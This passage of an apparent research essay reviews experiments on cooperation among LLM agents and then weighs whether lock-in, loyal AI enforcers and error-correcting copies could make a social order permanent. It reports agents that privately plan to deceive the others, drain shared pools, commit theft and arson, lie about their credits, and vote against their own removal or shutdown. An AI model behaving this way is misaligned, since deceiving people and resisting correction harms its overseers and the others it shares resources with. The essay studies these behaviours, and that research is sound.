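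In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when the agents aren't equals. For up to 12 rounds, four agents shared a $120 pool that regrew by doubling, as in GovSim. Taking $3 earned an agent 1 point, but every agent, including the taker, lost 0.75 points because the money left in the pool paid out equally to all four. So taking more left an agent slightly better off in that round but the group much worse off.

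In three versions of the game, one agent moved last and saw what the others had taken. A "boss" had the same limit as everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that remained. In the last version, the king also announced the size of the pool and could lie about it. For six of the eleven models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs for each figure:

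| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The equals probably succeeded partly because the game was easy. Even GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded every time, perhaps because Borah's rules directly reward everyone for leaving money in the pool.

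The failures under a king had little to do with arithmetic. GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but under a king its pool collapsed in the first round. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation. In the surviving runs that Borah examined, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share. Their restraint may therefore have depended on having more rounds left.

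Borah's weaker agents couldn't talk, punish the king or join forces against it. The results are good evidence that unequal power is dangerous when coalitions are impossible, but they don't test whether a coalition would have worked. Power over laws may also be less harmful than power to take from others. When Rehm let one agent pass laws without a vote under severe scarcity, 6 of 40 groups succeeded instead of 1, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

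A single member can ruin a group without any special power. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI chatbots. In one set of documents, most users wanted to exploit others. When one agent trained on that set joined four ordinary agents in a shared-resource game, none of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. In every run, the agent privately planned during the first month to mislead the others. When the added agent was instead trained on documents about users who wanted to help people, 14 of 15 groups survived.

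The documents described human users, not how an AI should behave, so a belief that others are exploitative was apparently enough to make the agent exploitative too. A peaceful society would need some way to restrain or exclude such an agent. The fisheries Ostrom studied did this with clear membership and graduated punishments.

### Cooperation under selection

These groups kept the same members throughout, but a lasting order also has to survive changes in membership. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose an AI model and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote more than 9,000 strategies as programs. The programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and the only information they received was how many players had cooperated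 in the previous round.

After each generation, every user compared results with a random other user and was more likely to copy the choices of a user who had earned more. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. In groups of 64, only 9–19% of users across the three games still asked for cooperation at the end, and welfare reached 4–23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, 18–56% of users asked for cooperation, and welfare reached 57–91%.

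The public goods game helps explain why group size matters. The game doubles each unit a player contributes and divides the result equally among the group, so the contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperators are also more likely to be grouped only with one another when groups are small. If half the users ask for cooperation, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only cooperators, compared with about one in 18 billion billion groups of 64.

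This simulation is close to a worst case for large societies, since players couldn't communicate or identify cheats. Millidge's argument that competition produces cooperation depends on agents remembering who cheated and punishing them. The result still suggests that a society with thousands of centres of power would need either institutions to identify and punish cheats or smaller groups nested inside the whole. Users in the simulation also copied one another's choices of assistant, and the AIs themselves didn't reproduce.

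In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) gave agents information about one another's reputations. The agents started with 10 units each and took turns as donor and recipient. The recipient received double what the donor gave up. The more successful half survived each generation and passed on advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5.

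Those models are now old, but the choice of model still matters. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer ones in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with selection. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive populations in up to 77% of runs under some conditions, while GPT-5.4 Mini produced cooperative ones in 70% of runs with one style of prompt. The model's provider was the strongest predictor of the result.

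Changes over generations don't prove that selection caused them, because models might tend to make a strategy kinder or harsher whenever they rewrite it. In the Price equation, that would be a change between parent and successor, and the covariance term, which represents selection, could be zero. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore adds a comparison population without selection, and withholds the market's rules from its agents so that they can't plan around them.

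The kind of competition may affect violence as much as its intensity. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive, even under moderate pressure. Attacks disappeared when all agents survived and competed for mates instead. Digital minds might similarly compete peacefully for the right to copy themselves, but one lineage could still come to make up most of the population.

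### Conventions and committed minorities

A society without a ruler depends on shared conventions, and these can form without anyone imposing them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same name from a list of 2 or 10. Most populations had 24 agents. The agents' interactions amplified small individual preferences, so the population favoured some names more strongly than its members did at first.

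Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always used the losing name. They varied the minority's size to find how large it had to be for the population to switch, and counted a switch as complete once 95% of recent interactions succeeded (the last 72 in a population of 24). Some populations started out agreeing on the more popular name and others on the less popular one, since a convention that agents already lean towards may be harder to overturn.

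A simple model, separate from the experiment, shows why there is a tipping point. In the model, each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of a large population is committed to a new name, about 6% of the others switch to it before the spread stalls. If 17% is committed, each switch makes the next more likely until everyone uses the new name.

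Digital minds could easily create such a minority by copying themselves. A lineage that grew 1% faster than the rest each day would reach 17% of the population about five months before it reached half. But agents lose little by adopting a different name, and they would presumably resist harder if the new convention required them to give up their hardware.

How a convention spreads also depends on who talks to whom. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran the same world of 50 agents ten times, for about 700 simulated hours each time. The agents could contact one another freely through three platforms, but their networks shrank into lasting pairs. Such networks might make it hard for a committed minority to spread its convention, or for a coalition to form against a would-be ruler.

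### Crime and government over 15 days

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom and more time. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each of four towns used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents could choose from over 120 actions, including voting, theft, arson and punching one another, although the rules prohibited the last three. They needed energy to survive and could pass laws with 70% approval.

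| Town | Agents alive at the end | Successful crimes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 15 |

The crime totals for the single-model towns come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, an account by Emergence AI, the company that ran the study. Its total for the mixed town is 352, while the paper's is 237. Both accounts report one run per town, though the researchers ran each town several times and found the general pattern consistent.

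Towns with little crime differed in other ways. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crime because they did very little, and all of them died within seven days because they ran out of energy. Claude's agents were peaceful and governed actively, but 98% of their votes were in favour, which suggests little disagreement. They also told the most lies that the researchers could confirm. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have no credits left, or almost none, when the records showed that it had some.

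Wealth became most concentrated in the mixed town, where the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, reached 0.59 among the three survivors. By the usual formula, this means that one agent held at least 88% of the credits. The result shows how quickly deaths can concentrate the remaining wealth, but three survivors are too few to support a general claim about mixed societies.

Emergence AI writes that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. By the paper's count, the two Claude agents committed 3 of the town's 237 violations, in 8,168 actions, while two Gemini agents committed 216. Grok agents changed more, breaking rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained them, but chance is hard to rule out with three Grok agents and one reported run.

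The paper also calls the five outcomes attractors, but the study can't show that they are, because all the towns began in the same condition and nobody disturbed them on purpose.

Agents can also build institutions that nobody gave them. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents with limited budgets that began recording how much they trusted each contact. They later warned one another about a fraudulent marketplace and set up mutual aid. These are selected episodes, so they can't show how often such institutions appear or how long they last. Agents have also sometimes coordinated without permission outside research simulations, but these isolated incidents reveal little about which arrangements last.

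### Populations of one model

Agents that run on the same model are the closest existing equivalent to a group of copies, and in some ways they are very uniform. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all Llama agents were of the same cooperative type. Human populations contain several types, including people who let others do the work.

AI agents can behave uniformly without forming a superorganism, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. In seven of the eight models Rehm tested, agents were less willing to support their own expulsion law when it would remove them than when it would remove someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for such laws 85% of the time when the law removed another agent and 3% when it removed them. But a single sentence in the prompt could raise the rate at which agents accepted their own removal from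 2.5% to 91%. Perrault and Wilder found that wording had a similarly large effect on whether models would shut down for another copy, whereas Shulman's superorganisms would need members whose loyalty doesn't depend on how a request is worded.

Using several models may add less diversity than expected. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combined models from different families to write and review code, assess job applicants and review papers, and found that the families shared blind spots. The simulated towns differed greatly in crime, but models can differ in how violent they are and still make the same mistakes. A society with ten centres of power, each running on a different model, could therefore still be vulnerable to a single flaw.

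### What a better experiment would measure

All these runs are very short compared with the periods that matter for a lasting order. Borah's equals survived five runs of 12 rounds, or 60 rounds in total. Even if every round were an independent test, that result would be compatible with a collapse risk of nearly 5% a round, which would give a group only an even chance of lasting 14 rounds. The evidence is weaker still because Borah set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the five runs weren't fully independent.

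The agents also learned from human writing, and may be repeating human ideas about how a good member of a group behaves. *Same Method, Different Task* tested 540 agents, and none took the maximum in every round. For 141 of them, taking a lot was the only way to avoid bankruptcy and harmed nobody else. Between 22% and 32% of the agents in that position went bankrupt. They may have been following human ideas about cooperation rather than responding to the rewards, and minds shaped by thousands of generations of selection might not do the same.

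Experimenters chose the rewards, the punishments and usually the number of agents. Most experiments left out reproduction or simulated it by replacing strategies. In *Emergence World*, the mixed town approved a new member and prepared a welcome, but no new agent appeared. The agents also didn't control the computers they ran on, so none could pause a rival, steal its software or edit it to make it obey.

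A more informative experiment would give agents a limited stock of simulated hardware and let them copy themselves onto any machines they held. Researchers could vary how much force it takes to seize a machine, how fast lineages can grow, and whether agents can inspect one another's code. Each condition would need a comparison population without selection, and should be tested both in populations built from a single model and in populations that mix models. Some runs should start with many equal centres of power and others with one ruler, because researchers can only measure how often single rule ends in runs that start with it.

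Researchers should mainly measure the effective number of independent centres, the share of disputes that end in force, and how far the agents' values move from those of the first generation. They should also remove a centre or introduce an aggressive lineage partway through, to see whether the order recovers. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of collapse is below 0.1% a generation would take about 3,000 generations without a collapse. That would take a lot of computation if a language model chose every action, but Willis and colleagues had models write their strategies as programs and simulated 200,000 generations for each game and group size.

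## Whether an order can be made permanent

Any constant risk of collapse, however small, eventually ends an order. In the two-state model, a polycentric order with a 1% risk per century has about 2 chances in 10^44 of lasting 10,000 centuries. An order has a real chance of lasting for ever only if its risk keeps falling.

If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance of surviving is

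(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × …

This never drops below about 98%, because all the future risks add up to only 2%. How fast the risk falls matters more in the long run than how low it is at the start:

| Risk of collapse in each century | Lasts 100 centuries | Lasts 10,000 centuries | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 2 in 10^44 | 0% |
| Always 0.01% | 99% | 37% | 0% |
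| 1% divided by the order's age in centuries | 95% | 91% | 0% |
| 10% at first, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 1% at first, halving every century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

An order can be certain to collapse eventually even if its yearly risk of collapse keeps falling. This is the case if, for example, the risk each year is 1% divided by the order's age in years. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that the total risk over all years stays finite only if the yearly risk falls faster than in proportion to one divided by the time elapsed.

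In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". But longer terms can make power permanent only if the risk of losing it in each term also falls. If terms start at ten years and double each time, but the risk stays at 5% per term, leaders need 17 terms to cover a million years and have about a 42% chance of keeping power through them all. For a trillion years they need 37 terms, and the chance is about 15%.

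### Storing values without errors

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-In* that an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim that such an institution is technically feasible for almost any values its founders might choose, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

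The institution first has to remember what its founders wanted. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the full version of the argument, points out that the people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to know how they would judge dilemmas created by new technology. An institution could instead store whole minds, such as uploads of the founders, or AIs that had spent a long time learning how the founders would judge difficult cases. When a new case came up, the institution could run one of these minds and ask it.

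The stored minds also have to stay exactly as they were. A computer can keep several copies of each bit (a 0 or 1), compare them regularly and reset any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong only when at least two flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

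The economist Philip Trammell asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of any error. Finnveden answered with an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed that the computer checks every bit daily:

| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
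| 3 | The petabyte probably contains a million or more errors |
| 5 | The whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of being intact |

An earthquake could still destroy all five copies if they were in one building. Finnveden therefore proposed keeping five copies at each of five separate sites, assuming that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data and that the institution replaces any loss within a day. The probability that at least one site has the data at every point in the billion years is then about 99.96%. The scheme takes 25 times as much storage as the original data.

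Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for redundancy would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden replied that it would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He also suggested that random errors might split a society into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. If so, competition would favour societies that prevented errors, whether or not they cared about preserving their values.

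### Why a fixed number of copies fails

Trammell's underlying objection was that any fixed amount of redundancy eventually fails. That is correct, but by Finnveden's figures the 25-fold scheme has an even chance of lasting about 1.5 trillion years.

Sandberg and Armstrong answer the objection by letting the number of copies grow. If each copy has a chance *μ* of being destroyed in a given period, and the owner replaces lost copies before the next period, the chance of losing all *N* copies in the same period is *μ*^*N*. The chance of surviving forever is zero if *N* is fixed, but above zero if *N* grows with the logarithm of time, fast enough for the given *μ*.

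Suppose each copy of an archive has a 10% chance of being destroyed per century. An archive that always keeps three copies has only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 centuries. An archive that starts with three copies and adds another each time its age grows fivefold has about a 99% chance of lasting forever, and after a billion years it would have only 13 copies to maintain.

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from "common-mode" risks, which threaten every copy at once. One example is a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. A society could guard against this with several independent repair systems, but extra copies can't protect against changes that affect the whole universe. The expansion of space will eventually put new material out of reach, and matter may not remain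 stable enough to store information.

Even a tiny risk of this kind matters over a long enough time. Suppose that an order's risk of ending starts at 1% per century and halves each century until it reaches one in a million, then stays there. The order has about a 97% chance of lasting a million years, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion.

### Keeping working minds loyal

A digital mind can be stored unchanged indefinitely, but it has to learn in order to work, and what it learns may change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues would limit this drift by often resetting working AIs to a tested state, much as Shulman's superorganisms replace their members with fresh copies. For a major decision, the institution could start several copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. Copies that had learned less could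 also supervise those that had learned more. If the remaining drift were random, a majority vote among the copies would remove most of it.

Voting doesn't help if all the voters have the same flaw. Suppose that each of five judges makes a mistake in 10% of cases. The majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 10% if they all make the same mistakes.

Dai raised this problem in reply to Finnveden and colleagues. He imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's minds share a weakness in reasoning that leads them to accept it. Their stored values are unchanged, but they now spend their resources on something other than producing pleasure.

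Finnveden broadly agreed. He said a very conservative institution could let a few of its AIs develop technology while barring all of them from anything that looked like ethics or philosophy, but he thought this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that a society could stop philosophy and keep developing technology, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that what a society would lose by fixing its values in place mattered more than whether it could do so. If the only way to do it wastes 99% of what the future could be worth, few people would want to use it.

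Ageing is a smaller obstacle. Digital rulers needn't die or hand over power to successors who think differently, and Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Forethought also cites an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing, so most of the danger to a long-lived ruler would presumably come from other people.

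The proposed protection against other people is overwhelming force. An institution with no military or economic rival could use loyal AIs for every essential job, so nobody could harm it by refusing to work. It could even assign one loyal AI to watch each mind that wasn't loyal. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into a serious competitor, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

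They consider their arguments about storage and overwhelming force solid, but are less sure that an institution could exclude every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by ceasing to change at all. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

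The exceptions they list are aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and physical events that affect the whole universe. Hanson writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so the question isn't really whether it could last forever. An order could still last for those billion years.

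### Digital communities and competition

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks technology could remove most causes of social change in a world of digital people. Digital people needn't age, and a community that had filled its available hardware might never have a new generation. Whoever controlled the server could monitor everything that happened on it. The server could also restore the whole community to an earlier state whenever something important changed, such as who was in charge. Karnofsky finds this possibility frightening by default, though he can imagine good uses, such as protecting human rights.

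Competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still lose a war. Karnofsky gives three reasons why such competition might end anyway. The first society to develop advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries and take over. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody attacks them. Many centres of power could last in the second and third cases, but in the first a single ruler could preserve itself.

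Karnofsky thinks continued competition may lead predictably to hard-working and aggressive minds filling most of the galaxy. The remaining possibility is a world that stays free and unpredictable. He suggests that people might have to preserve it by enforcing some diversity and even randomness.

Karnofsky also points out that a society can choose lock-in at any time but may never be able to undo it, even if it meant the choice to last only a few years. In the two-state model, an open order keeps its risk *p* of falling to a single ruler, while *q*, the chance of recovering, could drop to zero. An open society therefore needs some permanent protection against lock-in, which is itself a kind of lock-in.

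### Whether many centres could do the same

Finnveden and colleagues rely on a single dominant institution, which a polycentric order by definition lacks unless it is a federation. But having many centres could itself protect an order. *Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes two ways to last, by being many or by being smart. A polycentric order can use both, while a single civilisation has to rely on being smart, a strategy that according to the paper has problems when the survivor can modify itself.

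A society with many centres of power could preserve its order the way a computer can preserve a bit, by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If one of five equal centres became aggressive, the others could defeat it and restore its earlier government from an archive. Suppose each centre has an independent 1% chance per decade of becoming aggressive, the others always repair it within the decade, and the order falls only if a majority become aggressive in the same decade. The risk of the order falling is then about 0.001% per decade, which gives it about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. With seven centres, the chance is about 97%.

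The comparison with error correction makes a world with many centres of power look more stable than it would be, because a flipped bit doesn't attack its neighbours. An aggressive centre could conquer a second before the rest reacted, and centres that ran the same software might all become aggressive at once. Still, Forethought names cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since a hack might bring down a centralised world but not a decentralised one.

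#### A constitution with loyal enforcers

MacAskill explains how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then either let that AI run the country or make every military and police AI obey the constitution. It would store copies of the original AI in several places and regularly restart the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

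He thinks two countries could make a treaty permanent in much the same way, if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs would uphold it. In principle, a hundred centres could do this too. They wouldn't need a common army strong enough to defeat them all, because each centre's own military AIs would refuse to attack the others.

To capture the enforcers, a centre would then have to capture the process that makes them. It could secretly build soldiers that weren't loyal to the treaty, or slip a flaw into the design that everyone used, which could turn every army against the treaty at once. If each centre used its own design, a flaw would do less damage, but inspectors would have to understand a hundred kinds of soldier instead of one.

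Loyal enforcers could also disagree about what the constitution requires. Suppose it forbids copying a mind against its will, and a mind that had always refused to be copied merges with another. If the merged mind wants copies, enforcers in different centres might in good faith reach opposite conclusions about whether to allow them, and prepare to fight over it. Forethought suggests interpreting an institution's goals centrally, or having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone acts. For a polycentric order, that means a court whose rulings every army obeys, so whoever captured the court would control the armies. Centres around distant stars would also have to act before the court could reply.

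#### Mutual vetoes

The centres could make capture harder by programming their enforcers to reject any change that lacked every centre's approval. An attacker would then have to control all 100 centres to rewrite the rules.

However, the same veto could block repairs, as it can in any treaty that only unanimous consent can change. If changes instead needed the approval of 80 of the 100 centres, an attacker would have to control 80 to impose a change but only 21 to block one. Raising the threshold would make changes harder to impose but easier to block.

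When something new comes up, any centre with a veto can keep the rules as they are, which can favour one side. For example, a centre with a new weapon that the rules don't mention can veto a ban on it. Giving every new centre a veto makes agreement harder as the society grows, but a centre without one has less reason to defend rules that others can change without its consent.

#### Limits on growth and copying

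Limits on growth would keep any centre from becoming stronger than all the others combined, and limits on copying would keep one lineage from taking over the centres from within. If every centre kept to these limits, the balance of power could stay the same for a very long time. The weak point is measurement, because small errors compound. If inspectors missed that one centre was growing 1% faster than the others each year, its size relative to them would double in about 70 years.

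New technology would keep changing what the limits ought to measure. A centre limited to a fixed number of minds could make each mind larger or faster. If the limit applied to machines, the centre could build better ones. Energy use might be the hardest measure to evade, but a centre that learned to compute more efficiently would still gain on the rest. The members would have to revise the limits repeatedly, and they could disagree each time.

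Limits on growth are especially weak against outsiders. Suppose the members agree to stop growing, while a group that never signed has a thousandth of their combined resources and grows 1% a year. It would catch up in about 700 years. The members could prevent this by claiming everything within reach before they stopped growing, or by forbidding anyone to leave. But forbidding members to leave removes one of the main protections that many centres of power offer, and taking an outsider's resources amounts to defeating it in a war.

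Constitutions have the same difficulty with outsiders, including minds that don't exist yet. MacAskill notes that a future society may be able to choose the preferences of nearly all the minds it creates. A society with many centres of power could therefore design newcomers to accept its rules. It would have few rebels, but the newcomers' agreement would not be evidence that the rules were good.

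Distance could preserve many centres without any of these devices. Forethought counts it as lock-in if independent groups set out in different directions and can never again coordinate. It also cites a prediction that, in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will make all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies unreachable. Many centres would then exist for as long as anyone survived, but within each group a single ruler could still take over and use violence against its other members.

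### The price of permanence

Early choices matter far more if they can become permanent. MacAskill's main conclusion is that events in the lifetimes of people now alive are fairly likely to have such lasting effects, so the future's value could depend on which path people happen to take. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

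Methods that protect an order from conquest also preserve its founders' mistakes. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people who grow up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. A society that designed its new members to accept its present norms could lose that source of correction, even without a dictator or surveillance.

A society can reduce this danger by making as little as possible permanent. Forethought thinks it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The institution could also become more stable over hundreds of years, as its members grew more confident about what they wanted. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open.

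Temporary commitments bring back the problem of constant risk. If a peace treaty expires every century and its members renew it 99% of the time, it has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 centuries. It could last if renewal became more certain each time, but its members would have to be less and less likely to want anything else, and their right to refuse might eventually become a formality.

Keeping the fixed part small doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the centres permanently forbid conquest and leave everything else open to change. If one of them later starts torturing the minds on its own machines, the rule protects it from neighbours who want to stop it. The founders could allow an invasion when 90 of 100 centres approve, which might save the victims but would also give any 90 centres a legal way to conquer the other ten.
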